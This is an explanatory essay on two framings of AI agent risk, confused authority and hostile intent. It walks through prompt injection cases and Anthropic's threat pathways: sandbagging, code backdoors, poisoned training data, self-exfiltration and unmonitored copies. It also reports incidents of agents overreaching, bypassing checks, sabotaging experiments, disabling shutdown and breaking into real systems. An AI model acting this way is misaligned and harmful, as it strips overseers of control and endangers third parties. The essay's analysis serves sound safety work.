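# Confused Authority or Hostile Intent: Two Ways to Frame AI Agent Risk

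## What a confused deputy is, and what a misaligned agent is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or issuing a refund, and other software carries them out. People who want engineers to limit such programs usually give one of two reasons. The first is that an outsider may trick the agent into misusing permissions that its owner gave it for a good purpose. Computer security researchers call a program in that position a confused deputy. The second is that the agent may pursue goals that conflict with what its operators want, which AI alignment researchers call misalignment.

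Suppose a company is about to connect an agent to its payment system, and someone proposes that software outside the model should check the account number and the amount before any money moves. Either of two dangers would justify the check. Someone may send the agent a fake invoice, or the agent may try to move money for reasons of its own. But the team's other precautions depend on which danger it has in mind. A team that worries only about fake invoices may relax when the agent is reading nothing from outside the company, while a team that worries about the model itself has to stay on guard even then. The two ideas also have quite separate histories.

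### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy called his account a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns code into something a machine can run, in a system directory named SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. To track which language features people used, Tymshare had the compiler write statistics to a file named STAT, also in SYSX. The staff enabled this by giving the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. That directory also contained the company's billing records, in a file named BILL.

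One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing, and the operating system opened it because the compiler had a license to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote Tymshare's billing records.

The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that directory. The customer had no right to modify BILL, but nothing in the system connected the request to the customer.

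Hardy finds a problem with each obvious repair. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output into other directories, but customers often have good reason to put it there. It could refuse to write into SYSX, but somebody with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but then the programmers would have to change the compiler every time anyone added another sensitive file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. It became wrong when the staff granted the license, and to notice this they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

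He traces the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. A customer lent it his authority by running it, and the license supplied the rest. The compiler should have used the license to write statistics and the customer's authority to write debugging output, but it "had no way of expressing these intents".

Miller, Yee and Shapiro's *Capability Myths Demolished* calls the underlying condition ambient authority, which is authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a building whose doors have no keys and open for anyone who is allowed through. A person using such a door never has to choose a key, and so never has to decide which errand the visit is for.

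Tymshare's first fix was a new system call that let a program "switch hats". If the compiler had been wearing the customer's hat, its request to open BILL would have failed. But some programs soon needed more than two hats, and the company had other kinds of permission besides file access. The last version of the file-opening rule that Hardy wrote down had fourteen "and"s and "or"s in it.

The solution he came to prefer is the capability token, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants access to it. (Security writers just say "capability", which has nothing to do with how able an AI system is.) With tokens, the compiler in the story holds a token for STAT and has no general license over the directory. A customer who wants debugging output hands over a token for the file that should receive it, instead of typing the file's name. He can't send the output to BILL because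 he has no token for it. The compiler no longer has to work out whose authority applies, because the token that identifies the file also grants permission to write to it.

Miller and colleagues note that a program that uses tokens can still be confused. If it tries each token it holds until one works, it loses the protection tokens offer. It has to keep each token tied to the purpose for which it was given.

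### How an AI agent becomes a deputy

A language model by itself only produces text. To make it an agent, a developer gives it descriptions of tools, such as a mail program, a database or a payment service. The model then writes a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it. A host program executes the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before choosing its next step. Public repositories held 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 for a single connection standard, the Model Context Protocol, according to a count cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026).

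The software around the model usually holds the credentials, which the organisation deploying the agent provides. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) lists typical ones: a payment key, a mailbox, a token for the customer database and a login for the company's servers. The situation resembles that of Hardy's compiler, but with more parties. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who asked for the task, the model that picks the action, the host that holds the key and the service that receives the request can all be different parties. Each is a possible principal, meaning a person, organisation or program on whose behalf something happens.

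Sometimes an agent resembles a confused deputy almost exactly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work. If the agent answers, it uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them, without anyone having to deceive it.

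The more familiar route is prompt injection, in which a language model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Operating systems keep programs and data apart, at least in principle, but a language model receives its operator's rules, the user's request and the web page it fetched as one run of text. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) call this "context flattening" in *Silent Egress* and write that models have limited ability to prioritize a user's command over a sentence from a web page. So a stranger who could never obtain the company's payment key may be able to influence a program that has it.

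Mellafe Zuvic summarises a sandboxed test of 27 models in which the planted text presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. The cheaper models, the sort a company would choose for high-volume work, attempted the action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for flagship models. The test harness stopped every attempt from having any effect, but the rates are high enough that a designer should expect planted text to sometimes lead a model to attempt a forbidden action.

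Hardy's compiler could not keep two principals apart. Lan and colleagues argue that a language model agent is instead unsure what its principal meant, because it cannot reliably tell the user's request to read a page from instructions written on the page. This difference affects the remedy, because a capability token settles whose authority the agent is using but does less to stop the agent from misreading the purpose. An assistant with a valid token for sending the user's mail can still send the wrong message.

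Neither the compiler nor the injected agent needs a purpose opposed to its owner's. Lan and colleagues say the weakness they study comes from "architectural trust assumptions rather than model misalignment". The confused-deputy frame applies this view to agent risk in general. In this frame, the system has good intentions, or at least no particular ones, and the harm comes from the authority it legitimately holds.

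### The argument that an agent may act against its operators

Misalignment is a lasting tendency of a model to act against what its developers or operators intend. The term is broad. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, applies it to flattering users and to writing code that hard-codes the answers to a test, but reserves "sabotage" for a narrower and more dangerous kind of behavior. The intent frame is mostly about the dangerous cases, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with those of its operators.

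The main argument behind the misaligned-agent framing is older than today's language models. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. In a March 2008 conference talk, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly against its goal. If it can foresee the consequences of its actions, it will try to prevent being switched off, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself.

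By the same reasoning, a robot has reason to resist its owners replacing its goal, because it would then stop pursuing the present one. It also has reason to acquire more energy, computing time and material, which would help with almost any goal, and a goal that concerns only chess gives it no reason to care who loses out. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Summaries often omit that qualification, but it makes the argument a case for careful design and leaves open how hard that design is.

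The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, split the case into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so we cannot count on a very capable system to be wise or kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with widely different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, keeping their final goals intact and gathering resources, because these help with nearly any final goal. Bostrom disliked calling these intermediate goals "drives", since we wouldn't say that people have a drive to file tax returns, even though most people file them.

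Bostrom also argued that an agent may cooperate because cooperation currently serves its goal, and that it will stop if the situation changes and something else serves the goal better. On this view, a long record of good behaviour is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in future than it would be for a compiler, since it may only show that the situation has not yet changed.

Neither author says much about how a system would come to have an unwanted goal, and Omohundro mostly supposes that the designers supplied it, perhaps buried somewhere in an algorithm. But developers of modern language models do not write a goal into them. They adjust a model until its outputs score well, and more than one underlying tendency can produce the same scores. There is some evidence that the wrong tendency can result. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a November 2025 Anthropic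 paper about reward hacking, which is collecting the score without doing the work the score was supposed to measure. An experimental model trained in real coding environments went on to hide its aims and sabotage safety tools, which nobody had trained or told it to do. Anthropic also looked into why Claude had resorted to blackmail in test scenarios. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models.

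The argument has weak points. Omohundro relies on the claim that advanced systems will come to behave like the rational agents of economics, pursuing a consistent set of preferences in every situation. A system with muddled or short-lived aims would have much less reason to protect them. Bostrom writes mainly about hypothetical machines far beyond human ability, and he allows that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent with poor technology or strong competitors. His orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, but much of the disagreement about the intent frame is over which minds a given training method is likely to produce.

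Experiments with current models settle only part of the argument. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) put twelve models through a simulated job at an AI laboratory, twenty times each. In the scripted history, the model had objected to an experiment and its manager had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs, though many of them intervened without permission and told the team. The researchers were looking for failures and had tuned the scenario against some of the models, including Gemini, which also remarked in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The experiment does show that a current model can secretly work against an operator's explicit decision without any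 attacker being involved. It is weaker evidence for the chess-robot part of the argument, because the script supplied the grievance and the model was not protecting itself or acquiring anything.

Lynch and colleagues distinguish this from harmful compliance, where the model carries out a user's harmful request. They also want to know, in each case, whether the model missed the problem or saw it and went ahead, because the two need different safeguards.

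### Overreach

In many real incidents, nobody has tricked the agent, and the agent has no goal that conflicts with its user's. In August 2026, Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reported on an Australian man who had asked his AI assistant to book him into a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw in the booking system and used it to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. Nobody had fed it malicious text, and it was trying to get the man into his class.

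An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what it was allowed to do in order to finish its task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives two mundane examples: an assistant that phones the airport when the task does not require it, and one that reads the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured overreach in four coding products over about 7,500 runs, using harmless requests that an agent could complete without overstepping. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish. Another looks like an old backup but is the only copy of the passwords for a live system, and three of the four products deleted it. In a set of paired scenarios, removing only the passage that stated what the agent was allowed to do raised the rate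 of overreach in Anthropic's Claude Code from zero to 17.1%. That looks more like bad guessing about limits than opposition to them, although the researchers suspect that an agent which reads its limits in the prompt is just matching the text. The surrounding software also made a large difference. The same model, Sonnet 4.6, overreached in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which product it was running in.

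Bad guessing does not explain every case, though. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and others in which it used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. The company reports minimal real-world impact. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases where agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, scores each case separately for overreach and deception. Of its 44 incidents, 25 have elements of both, and it is harder to describe an agent as merely eager when it hides what it did.

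In Scientific American, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, discussed an OpenAI agent that had entered a live system while pursuing its assigned objective. He was willing to call the agent "rogue" in the sense that its behaviour was far from what OpenAI intended, but not in the sense that it had developed malicious goals.

Either frame can still fit such cases. Someone who thinks in terms of confused authority will say that the agent had more access than the job required, or that some service failed to check a request. Someone focused on intent will cite Omohundro, who said in 2008 that a capable system would treat barriers as "problems to solve". His argument doesn't depend on where the goal came from, so it applies even when the goal concerns something as ordinary as a fitness class.

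## Writing each frame down as a threat model

Security engineers often start by writing a threat model. For both frames, it should state what the designer is protecting, who or what the adversary is, what the adversary controls, which parts of the system the designer trusts, and what counts as failure. Writing this down forces people to settle details that a general worry about agents leaves open.

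### Confused authority

In the confused-deputy frame, the designer is protecting whatever the agent's permissions can reach, such as a customer database or a bank account. The adversary lacks those permissions but controls some of the text the agent reads. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* assumes that attackers can write prompts, plant text in web pages and emails, and corrupt the notes an agent keeps between sessions, but can't retrain the model or alter its code. It also assumes that ordinary login and access-control systems are in place, though it warns that these may not be enough.

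Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, make the harsher assumption that an attacker may control everything the model outputs. They trust only the software that issues and checks permissions. (They work for a company that sells such software.) By their standard, the system fails if a completely hijacked agent can exceed the authority someone explicitly delegated to it. So an engineer can believe that a model has no bad intentions and still not trust anything it produces. A hijacked agent is about as dangerous as a hostile one, though the attacker first has to get the model to read some text.

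The *Framework* paper also gives a formal condition for a confused deputy. It represents permissions as a set of pairs, R. If (Alice, Alice's calendar) is in R, then Alice may use her calendar. The agent has its own entries in R. A confused-deputy attack occurs when a logged-in user asks for something, the agent uses a resource to provide it, and

(user, resource) ∉ R, while (agent, resource) ∈ R.

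In words, the user lacks access to the resource, the agent has it, and the agent uses it for the user.

For the employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salary, the pair (employee, personnel database) is not in R, but (agent, personnel database) is, so the agent meets the condition if it runs the query. If the head of payroll has access and makes the same request, the first part of the condition is false and the query is fine. The agent might send the same query in both cases, so an engineer couldn't tell them apart by inspecting it. But a program can do an ordinary check of the requester's permissions before the query runs, with no judgment required from the model.

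### Whose permissions count in a prompt injection

The salary case is simple because the person giving the order is also the person who lacks access. In a prompt injection, they are usually different people. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise customer emails, and one email contains an instruction to send the company's customer records to an outside address. The email's author isn't allowed to see those records, but the manager is, so the pair (manager, customer records) is in R and the formal condition is false even if the agent sends the records to a stranger.

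The obvious repair is to replace the user with the author of the text that caused the action. This still covers the salary case, where the employee wrote the request. But it covers too much. If a user tells a cooking agent to follow a recipe from a website, and the recipe gives an oven temperature, then the website's author has no permission to operate the user's oven and the agent does. Nothing has gone wrong, because the user chose to leave the temperature to the recipe. The restated condition therefore needs another clause:

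- the author of the text has no access to the resource, and the agent does;
- the text causes the agent to use the resource;
- nobody entitled to make that choice had left it to the author.

The *Framework* paper handles the recipe differently. It defines indirect prompt injection, which arrives through material the agent reads, as an instruction that comes from an unauthenticated source and leads to an action that does not serve the user's task. This definition gives the right answer for both the oven and the customer records, but it misses one of the paper's own examples. In that example, the user asks for ingredients and the recipe page specifies which of the user's payment cards to charge. The paper calls this a violation because only the user should choose the card, but it also says the purchase serves the task, so the case isn't an injection under its definition. The part of the paper's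 general formula about sources would also allow it, because that part accepts an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task. The restated condition catches the case, because the user left the temperature to the website but not the choice of card.

The restated condition is harder to check than the original. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as untrusted content borrowing the authority of the human at the start of the chain, and they recommend keeping one record of who delegated authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from. The salary check needs only the delegation record, but an injection check needs both records and must also establish which piece of content caused the action. The *Framework* paper treats identifying that cause as an open problem in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and says that current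 methods give only coarse answers. An engineer can therefore state the condition exactly and still have no reliable way to test a running agent against it.

Chains of agents add a further difficulty, since the *Framework* paper covers only one agent working for one user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that when one agent hands work to another, the second receives the instruction as if it came from a user, so the task looks fully authorised. An engineer who looked up the immediate requester's permissions would then see the first agent's instead of the ones that matter, which are those of the person who started the chain.

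### The model as adversary

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) contains a detailed threat model for the intent frame. It concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which the company was using heavily for its own coding, data generation and other agent work, sometimes with little human involvement. The danger is that a model with this much access might, on its own initiative, tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of serious harm later.

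The designer here is protecting the organisation's code, research and decision-making. The potential adversary is the model, which controls the code it writes, the data it generates and the conclusions it reports. Anthropic lists six failure "pathways", which are intermediate events that could set up a later disaster. Anthropic thinks most of the risk would have to pass through one of them or something similar.

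1. **Diffuse sandbagging.** Sandbagging means deliberately performing badly. The model could slow down or mislead safety research through many small failures, such as buggy code and unpromising suggestions. Each would be easy, but the model would have to do this very often to have much effect, without the pattern becoming obvious.
2. **Targeted undermining.** The model could interfere with a few important experiments or systems. Anyone who saw these actions would recognise them as wrong, but they might be rare enough to escape notice.
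3. **Code backdoors.** The model could leave weaknesses in the company's software that later models would find easily and people would not.
4. **Poisoned training data.** A model that helps to produce training data could use it to give its successors goals of its choosing.
5. **Self-exfiltration.** The model could copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an outside computer and keep running there.
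6. **Rogue internal deployment.** A copy of the model could run for a long time on the company's own machines without monitoring.

An earlier Anthropic report that covered Claude Opus 4.6 also included two other pathways, sabotage of research at other AI developers and sabotage of decisions in major governments. The April update leaves out pathways that depend on outside use because Anthropic had not made Mythos Preview generally available. Both of the other pathways are in Anthropic's August 2026 report, according to the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* (2026).

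The scope of the threat model is wider than "hostile intent" suggests. Anthropic excludes deliberate misuse by people and honest mistakes by the model, but includes misaligned actions that raise the risk, even if only as an unintended side effect. This matters because the company found no sign that Mythos Preview had coherent hidden goals, but did find that it was willing to break rules to finish difficult tasks. If the model ever left a backdoor, Anthropic thinks it would most likely be a by-product of getting around some technical obstacle. It expects the same of self-exfiltration, which might be an extreme shortcut on a long task, and it finds it plausible that the model would start an unmonitored copy of itself to escape a permission or rate limit. A good part of this threat model therefore concerns overreach with unusually bad consequences, though data poisoning is an exception, since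 a model rushing to finish its work would have little reason to do it.

It is also harder to say what the designer can trust. Dantuluri and Sundi can assume that the permission-checking software works. Anthropic has to consider a model that writes some of the company's code and might interfere with its own monitoring. The company knows that this monitoring has gaps and can be bypassed, but thinks the model is unlikely to exploit these weaknesses because it doesn't know about them and can't practise exploiting them. Anthropic rates every mitigating factor for the six pathways as weak or moderate, so its case depends on several of them working together.

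The argument also relies on Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview is not good enough at concealment to have hidden a dangerous goal throughout testing and internal use. The August report makes a similar claim about newer models, and *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* identifies it as the most important claim in that report. If such a claim is false, a clean test record is much weaker evidence, because a model that could hide its goals would have a clean record too.

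A model's ability therefore affects risk differently in the two frames. In the injection test that Mellafe Zuvic summarises, flagship models attempted the forbidden action less often than cheap ones did. Anthropic, by contrast, judged Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model so far but still rated its risk higher than that of any earlier model, though it called the overall risk "very low". A more capable agent can do more damage with the same bad tendency. Upgrading an agent could plausibly reduce the risk of confusion while increasing the harm it could do if misaligned.

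The *Framework* paper's notation can also express the intent frame. In an injection, the instruction comes from an outsider, while in what the paper calls agentic misalignment, the agent is the source of its own objective, as when a cooking agent copies itself elsewhere to avoid a shutdown. The definition is neat but hard to apply, because agents constantly write plans for themselves, so nearly everything they do follows partly from text they generated. An investigator would have to trace where the objective came from, which may not be clear from the agent's last written plan.

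### Lampson's hostile program

Fifteen years before Hardy's paper, *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described the problem of a hostile program. A customer runs someone else's program, which Lampson calls a service, on confidential data. Ordinary access controls can stop the service from accessing anything the customer hasn't given it, but the service needs to read its input and may pass that input to the service's owner. The confinement problem is how to prevent this for any program, including one whose author is trying to leak the data.

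Some leaks are obvious, such as a message to the service's owner. Others use channels that weren't built for communication. The owner gets a copy of the customer's bill, so the amount on it can convey a little information, and another program may be able to detect how heavily the service is loading the machine. One sufficient rule is that a confined program must keep no data between runs and call no other program. Lampson thought this impractical, since even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. His more workable rule lets a confined program call other programs if the customer trusts them or if they are also confined. A trusted supervisor, roughly the operating system, then has to control whatever else an outsider could observe. Because this may take substantial resources, he says some customers might prefer to cap the leakage and accept what remains.

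Hardy's assumptions are nearly the reverse of Lampson's. In Lampson's problem, the customer needs protection from whoever wrote the program. In Hardy's, the people who wrote the compiler were honest, and a customer's request caused the damage. The remedies differ for this reason. A compiler with capability tokens still has to use the right token for each file, and Hardy could expect it to because its programmers wanted the same thing he did. Lampson's rules have to work on a program whose author is looking for a way around them.

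Hardy calls Trojan horses, programs that hide a harmful purpose behind a useful one, the "companion problem" to the confused deputy. Such a program can abuse the authority it gets from the customer who runs it.

Capability tokens, Hardy's preferred cure for confusion, can also help with confinement, which depends on which tokens a program lacks. Miller and colleagues explain that a program can pass a token only to another program it can already reach. A group of programs with no connection to the outside therefore can't create one by passing tokens among themselves. KeyKOS, an operating system Hardy worked on, confined programs successfully. But the argument covers only communication that requires permission, and a program can send a signal by varying the load on a machine without having any permission to communicate.

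Lampson's problem resembles the intent frame because in both, the designer has to allow for a program that is working against the people who run it. Self-exfiltration is a leak to the outside, and a backdoor or a set of poisoned data is a little like a message that one program leaves for another to collect. Sandbagging doesn't fit the comparison. Lampson observed that a service may fail to perform as advertised, and he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program, though the customer would at least have the incorrect output as evidence. Anthropic warns that with sandbagging, the bad output may look like innocent error.

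Confinement is also awkward for an agent that is useful because it calls other programs and remembers earlier work, since Lampson's strictest rules would forbid both. A team that worries about intent therefore has to allow many of the connections that a confined program would lack, then decide which to restrict and which to watch. A team that worries about confusion can allow the same connections and concentrate on making sure each request carries the right person's authority.

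### Overreach has no adversary

Overreach is difficult to write down as a threat model because there is no attacker. The *Framework* paper gives the example of an agent that is supposed to order ingredients but also buys a frying pan because the recipe recommends a particular brand. The user did not agree to spend that money.

Anthropic separates overeager behavior from honest mistakes in its account of auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a second model blocks or allows the coding agent's riskier actions. An overeager agent understands what the user wants but takes steps the user wouldn't approve, such as using a password it happened to find. An agent making an honest mistake misjudges what an action will affect, perhaps because it thinks a shared system is only a test copy. Anthropic tuned the second model mainly on these two causes because it had real examples of them. It also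 lists prompt injection and misalignment as causes, but says it doesn't currently see agents pursuing their own goals in practice.

What counts as overreach depends on what the user meant to allow, which can be hard to determine. When Anthropic tested the second model on 52 real overeager actions, it let 17% through. In most of the misses the company examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. It needed to judge better how far the user's consent went, and more suspicion of the agent would not have fixed that.

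| | Confused-deputy frame | Intent frame | Overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer protects | Data and systems within the agent's reach | The operator's code, research, decisions and safeguards | Anything the user did not agree to put at risk |
| Adversary | A person who lacks the necessary access | The model | None |
| What the adversary controls | Text the agent reads and, at worst, all of the model's output | The agent's work, wherever it has access | Does not apply; the agent chooses its own methods |
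| What the designer trusts | Software that issues and checks permissions | People and monitoring outside the model, with reservations | The agent's grasp of the goal, but not of its limits |
| What counts as failure | The agent uses its access on behalf of someone who lacks it | The agent works against its operator, or badly weakens safeguards while breaking rules | The agent does more than the user authorised |
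| Main remedy | Connect each use of authority to the right principal | Restrict or watch everything the program can affect | Set clear limits and check each action against them |

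## Telling confusion from intent in a real incident

Suppose an AI company finds that one of its agents has deleted the code that was monitoring it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about how to investigate such cases, explains that the company's response should depend on why the agent did it. If the agent was trying to make a program run faster and did not realise what the code was for, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should prevent a repeat. But if the agent meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the company will need stronger and more expensive protection.

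The post counts a harmful action as a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and as misalignment if the system knew the action went against the user's intentions and took it anyway. Both definitions concern a single action, so to show that a model has a lasting tendency, an investigator also has to find out how often it does the same thing in similar situations.

An alarming action by itself is weak evidence of bad intent. The post lists ten cases in which researchers investigated worrying behaviour and found a more innocent explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, even after being told not to. This looked like self-preservation, but the behaviour disappeared when the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths. In another, the real search results contained planted, defamatory material about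 Anthropic, and Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results instead of reporting them. It had taken the material for a prompt injection, which its training had taught it to ignore.

A less comforting case on the list is Mythos Preview's rule-breaking, which Anthropic put down to eagerness to finish the job.

### Questions for an investigator

Five questions cover most of the ground:

1. Did text from an outsider lead to the action? If the behaviour disappears when the investigator removes that text and runs the agent again, the case fits the confused-deputy frame.
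2. Was the agent acting on a false belief? An agent that was only mistaken should stop once it has the facts.
3. Does the agent stop when someone makes clear that it lacks authorization? If it does, it had probably misjudged its limits, which points to overreach.
4. Did the agent hide anything from the people running it? Concealment suggests that it had some grasp of what they would object to.
5. Did it pursue anything that the task did not call for, such as copying itself or protecting itself from replacement? This would be the most direct sign of a separate goal.

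An investigator learns much more from finding concealment than from failing to find it. The post illustrates this with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that researchers asked to add an automatic check to a code library and then commit a file. The library already contained many errors, so the check blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, Kimi broke its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when the researchers reduced the number of errors, as one would expect if it was avoiding work.

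The researchers then let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would look at. A model trying to hide its cheating should have asked for a narrower review afterwards, but Kimi never did. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They warned that they could easily be wrong, since Kimi might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

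An investigator also has to think of the right explanation before testing it. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on the same problem, therefore begins each investigation by generating hypotheses, relying heavily on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Few people who saw only the invented search results would have guessed that Opus 4.5 was defending itself against a prompt injection. The paper also provides six simulated settings in which researchers can practise these investigations.

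Some incidents require little inquiry into the model's intent. In 2026, Meta's support assistant changed account recovery details for people who did not own the accounts. The assistant had permission to change those details and the people asking did not, so the case meets the formal condition for a confused deputy. An investigator can establish both facts from access records.

Overreach is harder to recognise from records like these, and it is common. Researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon reported in October 2026 that agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. That rate is within the range Qu and colleagues measured for one model in different coding products, though rates from different sets of tasks are not strictly comparable. If overreach is this common, an investigator who finds that an agent overstepped its limits without outside prompting should suspect overreach before a hostile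 goal, then look for evidence to the contrary.

### Anthropic's two explanations

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

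The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. Nobody had told the models which systems were off limits, and they were running without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's released products.

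Three models were involved, and they did rather different things:

- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs it attacked that company, and it got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.
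- An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment shut the target down on schedule. It went looking for the target online and broke into another organisation's systems, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. It tried to abandon the task seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's system, which it took to be part of the exercise.

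On July 30, Anthropic described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had mistakenly, but arguably reasonably, believed they were in a simulation. Their prompts ruled out internet access, and security exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target would not prove that anything was wrong. The models regularly called what they were seeing a simulation in their chains of thought. But Anthropic also said that Mythos 5 had gone further than was ideal, and that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognising a real system. It was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being told to.

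Anthropic's view changed over the next six weeks. By August 31, it was blaming both a failure of operational security and two problems with the models' alignment, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. On September 9, Anthropic withdrew the July account and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

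The new diagnosis combines "biased reasoning", Anthropic's term for a model's habit of interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing, with "recklessness", a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. The configuration error is still the immediate cause in the second account, and Anthropic thinks none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. But isolation would only have kept the models away from real systems, without changing how they behave when they reach one.

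### Replaying the incidents with different facts

To test why each model acted as it did, Anthropic's researchers used a method called resampling. They cut off the record of an incident at a chosen point, changed something the model had seen, and let the model continue from there many times. If it then took the harmful action less often, the changed detail had probably mattered.

Permission mattered much more to Opus 4.7's behaviour than whether the target was real. The model had already recognised that the company was real, so adding a registration record for a business that had existed for years made little difference. Anthropic found that the model interacted with the real site in about 69% of replays without the record and 67% with it. A notice stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interactions were reading rather than changing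 data or trying to get past a login. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

This fits overreach well, though the model was careless as well as mistaken. When researchers asked whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it did not. It could therefore work out that it lacked permission, but it raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays.

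The research model tried to find out whether it had reached the real internet. It ran tests and deliberated at length, then decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Anthropic showed a separate copy of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time. The copy took 66% of the pieces as signs of a real system, while the original had taken only 31% that way.

Anthropic takes this gap as evidence of bias. The comparison is not quite fair to the original model, because the company had told it there was no internet access, which gave it some reason to doubt what it was seeing. But its later answers support Anthropic's interpretation. Whenever researchers suggested that it had accepted signs of a simulation too easily and explained away signs of reality, it at least partly agreed.

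The resampling also made the most hopeful part of the July report less reassuring. Anthropic's researchers replayed the moment when the research model had recognised a real company and stopped. It stopped within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the original outcome may have been lucky. The model always stopped when they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying the environment was real, and never stopped when the sentence said it was simulated.

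The model also gave up much more readily when it had a way to do so. In another experiment, the researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible, and it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down. This suggests that some of its persistence came from the design of the test, as do the early Opus 4.6 model's failed attempts to quit.

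### Why Mythos 5 is the difficult case

Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided it was probably in a simulation, but never tested this systematically. When security scanners began installing the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

If the model acted because it falsely believed the systems weren't real, weakening that belief should have made it less likely to act. Anthropic's researchers tested this by adding signs that the systems were real at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, roughly the same rate as without the added signs.

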